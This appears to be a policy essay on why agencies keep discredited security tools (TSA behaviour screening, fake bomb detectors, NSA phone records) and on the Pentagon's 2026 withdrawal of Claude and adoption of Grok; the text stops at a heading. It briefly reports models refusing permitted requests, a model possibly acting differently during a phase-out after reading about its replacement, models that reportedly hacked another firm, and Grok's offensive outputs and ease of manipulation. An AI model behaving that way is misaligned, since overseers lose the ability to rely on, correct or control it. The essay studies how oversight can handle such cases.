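The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began deploying Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) in fiscal year 2007. Under this programme, officers watched passengers for signs of fear, stress or deception and picked some for closer inspection. *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the available evidence did not show that such signs identify dangerous passengers. GAO relied on four reviews covering more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years, which found that people's ability to spot deception was the same as or slightly better than chance. Techdirt's *TSA's $1 Billion 'Behavioral Detection' Program* (2013) quotes an accuracy of 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

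TSA had earlier warnings. In a 2008 study for the Defense Department, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, found no compelling evidence that observers could usefully detect fear or nervousness in real operations. In 2010 GAO criticised TSA for deploying the programme without first validating it. In November 2013 GAO estimated that TSA had spent about $900 million on the programme and advised it to limit further funding until it had evidence that the method worked.

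The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, disagreed. In comments printed with GAO's report, it defended its own 2011 study, which had found that the programme identified high-risk passengers more often than random selection did. It questioned how far research on spotting lies applied to its officers' work. It also argued that airport security has connected layers and that disrupting one could weaken the others. GAO considered the 2011 study's design too weak to validate the programme.

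Even a well-designed study would have struggled to test whether the signs reveal terrorists, because hardly any air passenger is one. Researchers have to count something more common, such as arrests or prohibited items, and hope that the same signs also reveal terrorists. A department that believes in its officers can always reply that the study measured the wrong thing. Testers of AI models have a similar difficulty, because they can't wait for a catastrophe and have to look for lesser misbehaviour instead.

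An official can use the argument about layers to defend almost any tool, because a test of one layer never shows how well the others would work without it. TSA could have tested this by withdrawing the officers from randomly chosen airports and sending teams with hidden weapons through airports with and without them. If the teams got through equally often, the layer was adding nothing. Agencies could test an AI model the same way, by taking it away from a random half of their analysts for a month. The agency would learn how much it needed the model, and no single official would have to answer for removing it altogether.

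Nothing in this dispute suggests that TSA officials thought the programme was useless and kept it to protect themselves. They had a study that supported it, and with thousands of jobs and a large budget at stake, they had ordinary motives for believing the study. Fear of blame may have made them more willing to believe it, but nobody can tell from the record.

### Fake bomb detectors in Thailand and Iraq

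The GT200 was a hand-held device with a swivelling antenna that was supposed to point towards explosives or drugs. It had no working parts. Its seller warned users that opening it might damage its sensitive technology. Experts who did open it found little more than an empty box, according to Thai PBS World's *GT200*. The Thai air force used it first, at an airport in the south, where the government was fighting an insurgency. The army followed, and Thai agencies eventually spent about a billion baht (some $30 million) on the devices.

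On 14 February 2010 the Thai government tested the GT200. Reuters' *THAILAND* describes 20 blind trials in which testers hid explosives in one of four boxes. The device found the right box four times, fewer than the average of five expected from guessing. A score of four is 41 times as likely from guessing as from a device that is right half the time. That result would have persuaded even the blame-averse official in the earlier calculation to drop it, but only if a good fallback were available, and the Thai army lacked one.

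Prime Minister Abhisit Vejjajiva announced the result two days later and stopped new purchases, but he did not ban the devices' use or recommend a replacement. Human Rights Watch (2010) noted that the armed forces said they would continue to use them, although the army had detained large numbers of suspected insurgents based on their readings. *PM: Army Must Stop Using GT200* (2010) reports that by 19 February Abhisit was demanding that the military stop. The army chief, General Anupong Paojinda, had publicly vouched for the device.

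The alternatives had drawbacks. Commanders worried that sniffer dogs would offend Muslims in the region. *PM denies any dispute with army over GT200* (2010) names two working detectors that the government considered buying, but Thailand had only a few of each because they were expensive.

Soldiers in the south were still using the GT200 more than two years later. *Thai army still uses fraudulent bomb-sniffing GT200 device* (2012) quotes *Bangkok Post* articles in which an army source called it supporting equipment and thought it "better to use the GT200 than to have nothing". A later army chief, General Prayuth Chan-ocha, insisted that the device worked and said he would respect any scientific test that proved otherwise, although such a test had taken place 29 months before.

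The army source was wrong that a useless detector is better than none. A soldier who trusts it may walk up to a bomb, or let one through while searching the wrong car. Bangkok Post's *Government bombs out* reports that in 2010 some of the troops were concerned that relying on the readings put them in danger. Their commanders kept the detector even though the people complaining had the most to lose. This suggests that officials respond to who is complaining as well as to the risk of complaint, since soldiers cannot easily end a general's career.

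Iraq bought a similar device, the ADE 651. Rudaw's *Abadi orders security to stop using ‘magic wands’ to detect explosives* traces it to a gadget for finding lost golf balls. Baghdad spent at least $85 million on the devices and put one at nearly every checkpoint. American and British commanders told the Iraqi government early on that the device was useless, according to Hendawi's Associated Press report on the eventual ban. In 2010 Britain banned exports of the device to Iraq, and British police arrested the director of the company that sold it.

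Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki then ordered an investigation. It was inconclusive and the device stayed in use, according to a news report quoted by Boing Boing (2016). The seller, James McCormick, had earned more than $40 million from Iraq alone, according to The Express Tribune's *Pressure mounts on Thai junta over fake bomb detectors*. In 2013 a British court sentenced him to ten years in prison, but the wands remained at the checkpoints after his conviction.

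On 3 July 2016 a minibus carrying 250 kilograms of explosives blew up in the Karrada district of central Baghdad and killed at least 250 people. The vehicle had come from another province and, The Jordan Times reported, would have passed at least half a dozen checkpoints, most of them probably equipped with the wand, a fake bomb detector. Prime Minister Haider al-Abadi ordered the device out of service the same day. He also reopened the inquiry into its purchase and called for X-ray systems at the entrances to provinces, according to The Irish Times' *Baghdad death toll rises as new security measures ordered*. *Iraq finally bans fake bomb detectors after July 3 blast* (Hendawi, 2016) includes a photograph of a policeman in Basra still using one eleven days after the order.

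Blame seems to have reversed after the attack, as it did for the coach who left a losing team unchanged. Before the attack, Baghdad had a bombing almost every day, so critics could have blamed the next one on whoever removed the wands. Afterwards, the public was angry at those who had kept them. Interior Minister Muhammad al-Ghabban offered his resignation two days later, although the Institute for the Study of War's *Iraq Situation Report* (2016) shows that he used the offer to demand more control over security. The case is not a clean example of blame reversing after a disaster, because bombs had been getting past the wands for years without leading to their removal, and the conviction in Britain had also made the fraud impossible to deny. A disaster may therefore have to be both unusually large and easy to connect with the tool before it changes who fears blame.

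After Abadi's order, soldiers at Baghdad checkpoints mostly waved drivers through, according to The New Arab's *Iraq's bogus bomb detectors finally banned after Baghdad blasts* (2016). The order had not reduced their ability to find bombs, but it had ended a routine that made them look as if they were searching, and anyone could see the change. An official who withdrew a poor AI model might meet the same reaction if analysts had no other way to get through their reports.

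### The phone records programme that the NSA stopped

The NSA once collected bulk records of Americans' phone calls, which showed who called whom and when, but not what they said. A review group appointed by President Obama concluded in December 2013 that this collection was "not essential to preventing attacks", as the Cato Institute recounts. In 2015, Congress replaced it with a narrower programme under the USA Freedom Act, in which the agency obtained phone companies' records for particular targets and people connected to them.

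Under the narrower programme, the NSA still received more than 434 million records in 2018 by targeting 11 people, according to FCW, a trade publication, though some were duplicates. The programme cost over $100 million in about three years. According to Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*, it produced 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have. After one of these, the FBI vetted a person and took no further action. The other led to a foreign intelligence investigation. The programme therefore cost about $50 million for each report that gave the FBI new information.

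The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, also found data errors and accidental rule violations that kept recurring although the NSA worked hard to fix them. In June 2018 the agency announced that it was deleting records. Early in 2019 it suspended the programme after weighing its intelligence value against its costs and its "compliance and data-integrity concerns". No attack or scandal forced the decision. Klein notes in *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein* that the programme was running when the board began its review, and that the agency had decommissioned the equipment by the end.

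Three things made stopping easier. The agency could count the programme's useful reports and found very few, so anyone who later blamed the suspension for a missed plot would have had to explain how a programme with two unique leads was likely to have caught it. The programme's errors were also on record, so each new one would have exposed the officials who kept it going to blame. Its legal authority was about to expire, and the agency would soon have had to defend the programme before a Congress whose leaders in both parties wanted to end it.

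The suspension was also much less final than it looked, because the Trump administration then asked Congress to renew the programme's legal authority permanently. An official who could restart the programme after an attack had less to fear from stopping it. An agency could make the withdrawal of an AI model reversible in the same way by keeping the contract and a stored copy of the model, although keeping a model that might be misaligned is a little riskier than keeping a law.

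Members of the board thought the phone records programme "not worth the candle", but they also warned against a cycle of "timidity and aggression", in which agencies do too little until an attack and then too much until a scandal. The programme ran during a period of caution that followed a privacy scandal. If the NSA had seen the same figures a month after a large terrorist attack, it might well have kept collecting the records.

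The case shows that security agencies can give up a tool without an outsider or a disaster forcing them to. It is weaker evidence about AI, because by 2019 the programme was far from mission-critical. Few analysts seem to have needed it, whereas a model that sorts reports for a whole agency has users in every office. Withdrawing the model would probably draw many more complaints.

### Why agencies kept the tools

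The table shows how long each tool stayed in use after strong public evidence against it. I've counted from the first such evidence that an official body issued or acted on.

| Tool | Evidence against it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Polygraph screening, Energy Department | October 2002 | Cut to about a tenth of the planned number in October 2006 |
| Polygraph tests, Defense Department | October 2002 | More than doubled by 2011, still in use in 2026 |
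| Airport behaviour detection | 2008 | Still running in November 2013 |
| GT200 | February 2010 | Still in use in July 2012 |
| ADE 651 | January 2010 | Ordered out in July 2016 |
| NSA phone records | June 2018 | Suspended in early 2019 |

In every case where officials gave reasons for keeping a tool, they feared leaving a gap. The Energy Department did not want to give up a tool that might catch a few spies, Homeland Security did not want to disturb a layer of security, and the Thai army preferred something to nothing. This fear can be concern for the public as much as fear of blame. None of these officials is on record as saying that they would be punished for an attack after a withdrawal, and none of the cases includes an official who was. The lack of such statements proves little, since people rarely put such motives in writing.

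Money is a weaker explanation for why agencies kept these devices than for why some bought them. The Thai government stopped ordering the GT200 in February 2010, and soldiers kept using it with no new contracts to protect. Money may have mattered for longer in Iraq, where suspicion of corruption in the original purchases gave the buyers a reason to resist any inquiry that might expose the device as a fraud.

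Reputation seems to have been important in the Thai case. Two successive army chiefs had told the public that the GT200 worked, and withdrawing it would have shown that they were wrong, even if no bomb ever went off. The players in RAND's exercise about FlowGPT faced the same embarrassment.

Many users also believed in their tools. Thai officers remembered times when the GT200 had pointed to a place where they then found a bomb. They had no similar record of the times it pointed where there was no bomb, or of the bombs it missed because nobody looked. An AI model, unlike the GT200, does find things, so its users have better reason to believe in it, but this also makes a rare fault harder for them to accept. A year of good summaries is strong evidence that a model can summarise, but poor evidence of how it would act if it could mislead its users without being noticed.

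Deterrence gives an agency a reason to keep a tool that does not work. If would-be spies or bombers believe that a polygraph or bomb-detecting wand works, some may stay away, and the agency loses this benefit if it admits its doubts. The National Research Council took this argument seriously for the polygraph. The argument has limited relevance to AI, because an agency mainly wants the work the model does. Even if rivals are deterred by the belief that an army has powerful AI, the army could encourage that belief with almost any model.

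Agencies cut back or dropped these tools after keeping them began to cause trouble. Scientists and senators objected to the polygraph, recorded errors embarrassed the NSA, and a massacre made the wands indefensible. Evidence that a tool was useless had much less effect on its own. If the pattern extends to AI, a laboratory's warning about a model will have the most effect when it reaches someone who can make trouble for the official who ignores it.

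### How often agencies keep doubtful tools

These cases cannot show how often agencies keep tools after evidence against them. Most are famous because an agency kept a tool too long. An agency that tested a detector, found that it did not work and dropped it would have produced no scandal, audit or newspaper story. Few withdrawals are as public as the 2026 removal of Claude from US military systems.

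Known cases are almost no guide to how often agencies keep a tool after strong evidence against it. Suppose agencies receive such evidence against 100 tools, promptly drop 90 and keep ten. Five of the ten become scandals, and one of the 90 attracts an official report. A researcher who collected the known cases would find five tools kept and one dropped, and might conclude that agencies keep doubtful tools more than 80 percent of the time, when the true figure is 10 percent. The researcher might find a similar list if agencies had kept 90 and dropped ten.

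Secrecy also makes these cases a less fair sample, because an intelligence service can drop or keep a classified tool without outsiders hearing of it. The NSA's decision became public through an unusual law and an oversight board. It appears here because it is an exception, and choosing one exception to set against several failures also skews the sample.

A better study would choose tools because there was evidence against them, not because agencies had kept or dropped them. Researchers could list every GAO report over 20 years that found a security tool unproven, then record whether the agency had withdrawn, restricted or kept the tool five years later. They could compare tools with and without a fallback, and tools whose failures become public with tools whose failures stay secret. The list would still omit tools that agencies dropped before any audit. To find some of those, researchers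 could trace what happened to all the tools an agency bought in a given year, including the ones nobody complained about.

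## The removal of Claude from US military systems in 2026

In 2026, during a war, the Pentagon withdrew Claude, a frontier model that its staff relied on. It did so because of a contract dispute, and nobody had found the model to be misaligned. The case is nonetheless the closest thing to a test of whether a security agency can give up such a model.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that in March 2026 Anthropic was still the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems. The Pentagon mainly used Claude there to summarise large numbers of intelligence reports and find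 patterns in them.

Claude was also part of the Maven Smart System, a platform built with Palantir that combines intelligence from many sensors into a single picture for troops. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described Claude as deeply integrated into Maven. Claude could not fire a weapon, and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official interviewed for Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, said the military used it more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent.

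### The dispute

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction on military use of its models and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control such weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws.

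Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department had "no interest" in using AI for either purpose, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain ‘risk’*. He objected to a company dictating how the military makes operational decisions. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who should decide how the military uses Claude.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but pointed out that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a legal label for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage national security systems, and the armed forces would lose Claude. Alternatively, he might force Anthropic to keep providing Claude under the Defense Production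 Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

### From the order to the last system

Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks.

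The order came just before a war with Iran, and the armed forces kept using Claude in it. Ticong (2026), in *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, presented this as a surprising use of a banned model, although the six-month phase-out allowed it. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day, and that AI was doing analysis that used to take days. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

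Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Her memo was dated 6 March according to CBS News, and 5 March according to the court. Contractors had to stop using the products in their Pentagon work by the same deadline. Davies would consider exemptions only for "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations where no viable alternative exists". A unit that wanted one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, and only Davies could approve it.

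These conditions made exemptions harder to get over time, because each rival model the Pentagon cleared for classified work gave units another viable alternative. They also required commanders who wanted to keep Claude to ask in writing, while those who removed it only had to follow the memo.

Another part of the Pentagon seems to have been adopting an Anthropic model at the same time. In April, according to news reports that the court cites, the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, a newer model that Anthropic had offered for defensive cybersecurity. It is unclear whether the agency needed an exemption. If the reports are right, the agency found Mythos useful enough to adopt even though its parent department had officially labelled Anthropic a threat.

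Many staff did not want to give up Claude. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) quotes a Pentagon technologist who said some colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to another supplier or to remove Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly.

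In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). At the end of August it added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, which already had Google's Gemini (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Davies's 180-day period ended on about 2 September. Eight days later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved off Anthropic and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

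On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report that draws on the BBC's, adds that the department had planned to finish by the end of August but took longer because Claude was in several systems. The withdrawal took 220 days, counting from the order to the BBC's report.

Michael had said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". If so, the last tenth of the work was in other, less prominent systems. During a withdrawal on safety grounds, a misaligned model might still do harm through a few forgotten workflows, and a senior official who believed that the work had moved would have no reason to look for them.

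The courts disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for the company's criticism, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Seventeen former officials have since asked the appeals court to reconsider, warning that its decision threatens every defence contractor (Vincent, DefenseScoop, October 2026).

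### Agencies that stopped within days

Most civilian agencies had to stop using Claude at once. The table, based on the court's account, shows how quickly some of them acted.

| Agency | What it did | Time after the order |
|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration | Suspended all Anthropic models on its AI service for other agencies | Immediately |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise Claude | 1 day |
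| Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended access to Claude | 4 days |
| Treasury | Removed Anthropic's models from its systems | About a week |
| Pentagon | Ended its use of Anthropic's products | About 7 months |

The same president gave all these agencies the order, so they could all blame him if something went wrong. The Pentagon's much longer withdrawal was therefore probably due more to its dependence on Claude than to fear of blame. The comparison is imperfect because Trump's order itself gave the Pentagon more time, but presumably he did this because he or his advisers knew how hard it would be for the armed forces to stop using Claude.

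Some agencies that moved fast did not yet know what they would lose. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was disabling Claude, and on 2 March told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An agency that disabled a model during an intelligence operation without knowing what depended on it could do serious damage. Both the health department and the Pentagon would have saved some time if they had already had a list of everything that depended on each model.

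### What the change cost

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was simple to take one model out and install another. The security approvals and software changes took longer. Each replacement needed approval before it could run on a classified network, and Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and had to rebuild parts of the software. Developers also lost the agents they had made to search large amounts of data.

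Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated in March that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The whole withdrawal took about seven months. He may have been describing the normal procedure, which the Pentagon sped up, or some teams may have found replacements that needed less work than he expected. In either case, people who depend on a model may overestimate how long it would take to replace. An official deciding whether to withdraw a suspect model would hear mostly from such people.

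The public evidence of how the removal affected missions is anecdotal. In March an official told Air Force Times that staff were doing some of Claude's work by hand, searching large datasets with tools such as Microsoft Excel. An IT contractor called Claude the best model and said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael was telling reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Both the contractor and Michael had reasons to favor their accounts, since the contractor's colleagues had only just persuaded operators to use AI and Michael was defending a change he had helped bring about.

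Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account produced as much work as four hours on government systems. Most of that difference had little to do with the withdrawal. The official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, where staff could not build agents or connect the models to their email, and a different model with the same limits would probably have been nearly as slow.

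Kahn noted that analysts who have used a model for months learn which of its answers to check. After a switch, they may keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones, so Kahn expected a slightly higher risk in the first weeks that people would trust the new model too much. This risk would arise even if the replacement were better than Claude. An agency could reduce it by training analysts on the new model before removing the old one.

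The Pentagon could still measure some of these effects. Its units switched at different times between March and October, so it could compare units that had switched with units that had not in the same week of the war. It could measure how long analysts took to process a report and how often a second analyst found a mistake in it. The results would give the next official deciding whether to withdraw a model a figure based on evidence for the chance that withdrawal causes a mission failure. The 5 percent used in earlier calculations here was only an illustration.

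### Who feared blame, and for what

The argument about blame predicts that officials will fear the failures that follow a withdrawal, but Michael has described fearing failures caused by relying on Claude. In January 2026, after American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether they had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic considers this a routine question, but Michael took it as a sign that the Pentagon might lose access. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, quotes him asking "what if this software went down", or refused an instruction in the next raid, and "we left our people at risk?" He went to Hegseth, and the department's leaders realised how much they depended on one supplier "without another alternative".

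Dependence therefore gave these officials a reason to remove Claude. In the threshold calculation, only withdrawal could cause a mission to fail, but a model that stays in use can also fail during an operation, by refusing a request or giving a bad answer. If an official thinks both failures are equally likely and expects the same blame for either, the two risks cancel out. Even weak evidence of misalignment would then be enough to justify withdrawing the model.

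It is harder to say how realistic Michael's fear was. He wrote in a memo justifying the designation that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

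A refusal was more plausible, because training can make a model decline some requests without anyone intervening. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. The Pentagon used a different version, which it and its cloud suppliers tested before approving. Testing would probably catch frequent refusals of ordinary military requests, but it could miss refusals that happened only in rare circumstances.

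Fear of sabotage may not have been what moved the department. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. An official who expected sabotage would be unlikely to negotiate to keep the supplier. Perhaps Michael worried about depending on a company that might object, and found sabotage easier to argue in a legal memo.

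Whatever their private reasons, both sides were careful about who would be blamed if troops were harmed. The Pentagon said that it would not let a supplier restrict a critical capability and "put our warfighters at risk". Amodei said it was a priority for Anthropic that troops not be "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations", and repeatedly offered to help with the switch to another model. Trump accused the company of putting American lives at risk and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out. If an operation had failed during that period, the public would already have heard the president blame Anthropic.

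Hood would call this blame avoidance. A leader who withdraws a model over a dispute with its developer can blame the developer for both the withdrawal and its consequences. Shifting the blame is harder after a safety warning, especially if the developer reported the fault. Developers who expected the same treatment as Anthropic might also become less willing to report faults.

One official said lower-level staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". They expected keeping Claude, rather than removing it, to hurt their careers. The people who delayed mentioned the quality of the tool, the work they would lose and the chance of a settlement. In the published accounts, none of them said they feared blame for a failed mission. Their delay is therefore better evidence of mission need and ordinary attachment to a good tool than of fear of blame.

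### What an order does to the calculation

An order from the president leaves subordinates with little to fear from a later inquiry, because they can cite it. State Department staff, for example, passed on instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic "[p]er POTUS" (the president of the United States).

In the earlier example, a superior who took responsibility cut the chance that people would trace a later failure to the official from 0.8 to 0.2, which lowered a blame-averse official's threshold from 100 to 25 percent. Davies's exemption rule could affect the blame for keeping Claude, because a commander who kept it had to sign a request. If this raised the chance that people would trace a later harm to the commander from 0.2 to 0.8, the threshold would drop further, to about 6 percent.

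Subordinates who disobey an order can also expect punishment whether or not the model is dangerous. With the order in place, the expected blame for withdrawing the model is 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01. An official who expected more blame than that for disobeying would remove even a model that everyone knew to be safe. An order overcomes fear of blame, but it does so by making the evidence irrelevant to the people who carry it out. Whether the withdrawal is wise then depends entirely on the person who gives the order.

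The evidence in this case was thin. According to the court, the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael finished three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. The memo warned that the Pentagon would have to run a "black box" with possible hidden biases or backdoors. That description fits any frontier model, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than the others. If black boxes had been the concern, the Pentagon would have had to reject the replacements too.

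American law would probably allow a Pentagon leader to drop a model for safety reasons. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference in how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. At a hearing in May, two of the judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The San Francisco court struck down the penalties against Anthropic but accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

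### How far the case reaches

The withdrawal is better evidence about mission need than about fear of blame. If the Pentagon had been unable to work without Claude, it could not have removed it in seven months of war, so mission need was an obstacle it could overcome in this case. But because a presidential order was in force, we would expect officials to remove the model whether or not they normally feared being blamed for it. The removal should therefore hardly change anyone's estimate of how strong that fear usually is.

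The removal was also unusually easy in several ways. Rivals with capable models were eager to take over, and one signed a deal within hours. Anthropic offered to help. Some contractors already had alternatives, and Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single supplier. An agency that had spent several years adapting one model to secret work might find no comparable replacement.

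Most importantly, nobody had to act on uncertain evidence, because both sides acknowledged that Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. A leader who withdraws a model after it fails a safety test risks acting on a false alarm, and in the earlier example about nineteen in twenty such alarms were false. Critics called the Claude order illegal, excessive and, in Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's words, "shortsighted, self-destructive", but they could not deny that Anthropic had refused.

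Trump and Hegseth also wanted to remove Claude, and said so publicly with relish. They could claim credit for standing up to a company that, as they saw it, wanted a veto over the armed forces. Withdrawing a model over safety concerns would bring them less credit and would fit poorly with the Pentagon's strategy, which treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment. A leader with those priorities might just as easily order staff to keep a suspect model. Three days before the ban, Hegseth had raised the possibility of forcing Anthropic to keep supplying Claude.

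A warning about misalignment also has to reach someone with the power to order a withdrawal. Michael could go directly to Hegseth, and he described a vivid danger, that of soldiers being stranded in a raid. An analyst who had noticed something odd in a model's logs would have to get past several layers of managers and would have a much more abstract danger to describe. Orders from leaders therefore overcome the problem of unequal blame mainly when the leaders already care about the issue. To use such orders for safety, an agency would need a way for its testers to warn its head directly.

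Seven months may also be too slow. If a dangerous model's risk is spread evenly over two years, a 220-day phase-out still exposes the agency to about 30 percent of it. The delay was acceptable for Claude because the Pentagon had no evidence that it was dangerous, but it would be hard to defend for a model that was probably misaligned. Such a model might also act differently during a long phase-out if it could read emails about its replacement. The agency could cut it off from the most sensitive networks in the first days and take longer over the rest.

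Replacing one frontier model with another removes less risk than it seems to, because the new model is also unverified. OpenAI was one of the Pentagon's new suppliers, and by that August some of its models had hacked another AI firm. In the earlier example, the public's threshold was 0.5 percent with a tested fallback that was assumed to be harmless. If the fallback is a model with a 1 percent chance of being just as dangerous, the threshold rises to 1.5 percent, because switching removes only the difference between the two risks.

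The Pentagon has at least made the next withdrawal easier. Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic, and that the main aim now was to have several. Because ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are all approved, the Pentagon could drop one and move its users to the others without waiting months for security clearances. This would not help if the models shared a fault, as they might if their developers had trained them in similar ways. The Pentagon would then have to withdraw all of them at once, and its analysts would need a manual procedure they had practised recently enough to remember.

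## What agencies did when models misbehaved

The Pentagon removed Claude over a contract. In the same year it gave its staff two other chatbots, Grok and ChatGPT, although models from the same companies had misbehaved in public. The Grok and ChatGPT cases are more relevant to the argument, because officials had evidence about how the models behaved and had to decide whether to go ahead.

### Grok on military systems

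In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself MechaHitler, according to DefenseScoop. On 14 July, days after xAI apologised, the Pentagon announced contracts with xAI and three rivals, worth up to $200 million each, according to AFP's *Pentagon inks contracts for Musk's xAI, competitors* (2025). The department told NBC News that several frontier models had produced "questionable outputs", but that the risks "did not warrant excluding use of these capabilities" and it would manage them while it developed prototypes. The office that awarded the contracts did not answer written questions about why it had chosen xAI, a late addition to the list.

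Neither mission need nor unequal blame explains this decision well. The Pentagon had three other suppliers, and the armed forces had not yet used Grok, so no operation depended on it and nobody could have blamed a failed mission on its loss. Favouritism is not an obvious explanation either, because Musk had just fallen out with President Trump in public, as CBS News' *Pentagon to start using Grok as part of a $200 million contract* points out. Senator Elizabeth Warren nevertheless raised the possibility that Musk was benefiting improperly from his time in government, in *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025).

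The department may have meant what it told reporters. A tendency to write offensive posts is not much of a danger in a model that sorts supply records, and testing a prototype is a reasonable way to look for worse faults. Still, the posts were evidence that xAI had trouble controlling its model.

By February 2026, some of the objections concerned security. Six Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth that month about his plans for Grok (Clifford, 2026, *Grok Bot Usage By Defense Department Queried By Senate Democrats*). Officials at the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, had warned that Grok was too compliant and easy to manipulate, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*. The NSA had judged Grok a higher security risk than Claude in a 2024 review, according to *Pentagon Clears Musk’s Grok for Classified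 Use Despite Safety Warnings*, a digest of press reports by Particle.news.

That February, the Pentagon signed an agreement to allow Grok on classified systems and began removing the model that the NSA had rated safer. The review was about two years old, and both companies had released new models since. Warren objected again in March, warning that Grok might leak military plans (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). On 31 August, Grok became available on GenAI.mil, cleared to handle sensitive unclassified information. An official told Vincent that the department wanted to offer "a diverse suite of AI capabilities" and avoid depending on one vendor.

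Mission need explains the 2026 decisions better than it explains the 2025 contract. The Pentagon was quarrelling with the only company whose models ran on its classified networks, so it needed replacements. It also wanted several suppliers, which gave it a reason to accept a model that other officials distrusted.

A warning about Grok reached the top of the government. According to Particle.news, Ed Forst, the head of the GSA, raised his concerns with the White House, and its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later called xAI. The company said that it had a separate platform for government and that safety fixes were under way. Emil Michael's worry about Claude also reached the top and led to the model's removal, so officials' access to powerful people can't explain the different outcomes. Michael was warning about a supplier that had refused the Pentagon's terms, while xAI was offering to help.

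### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

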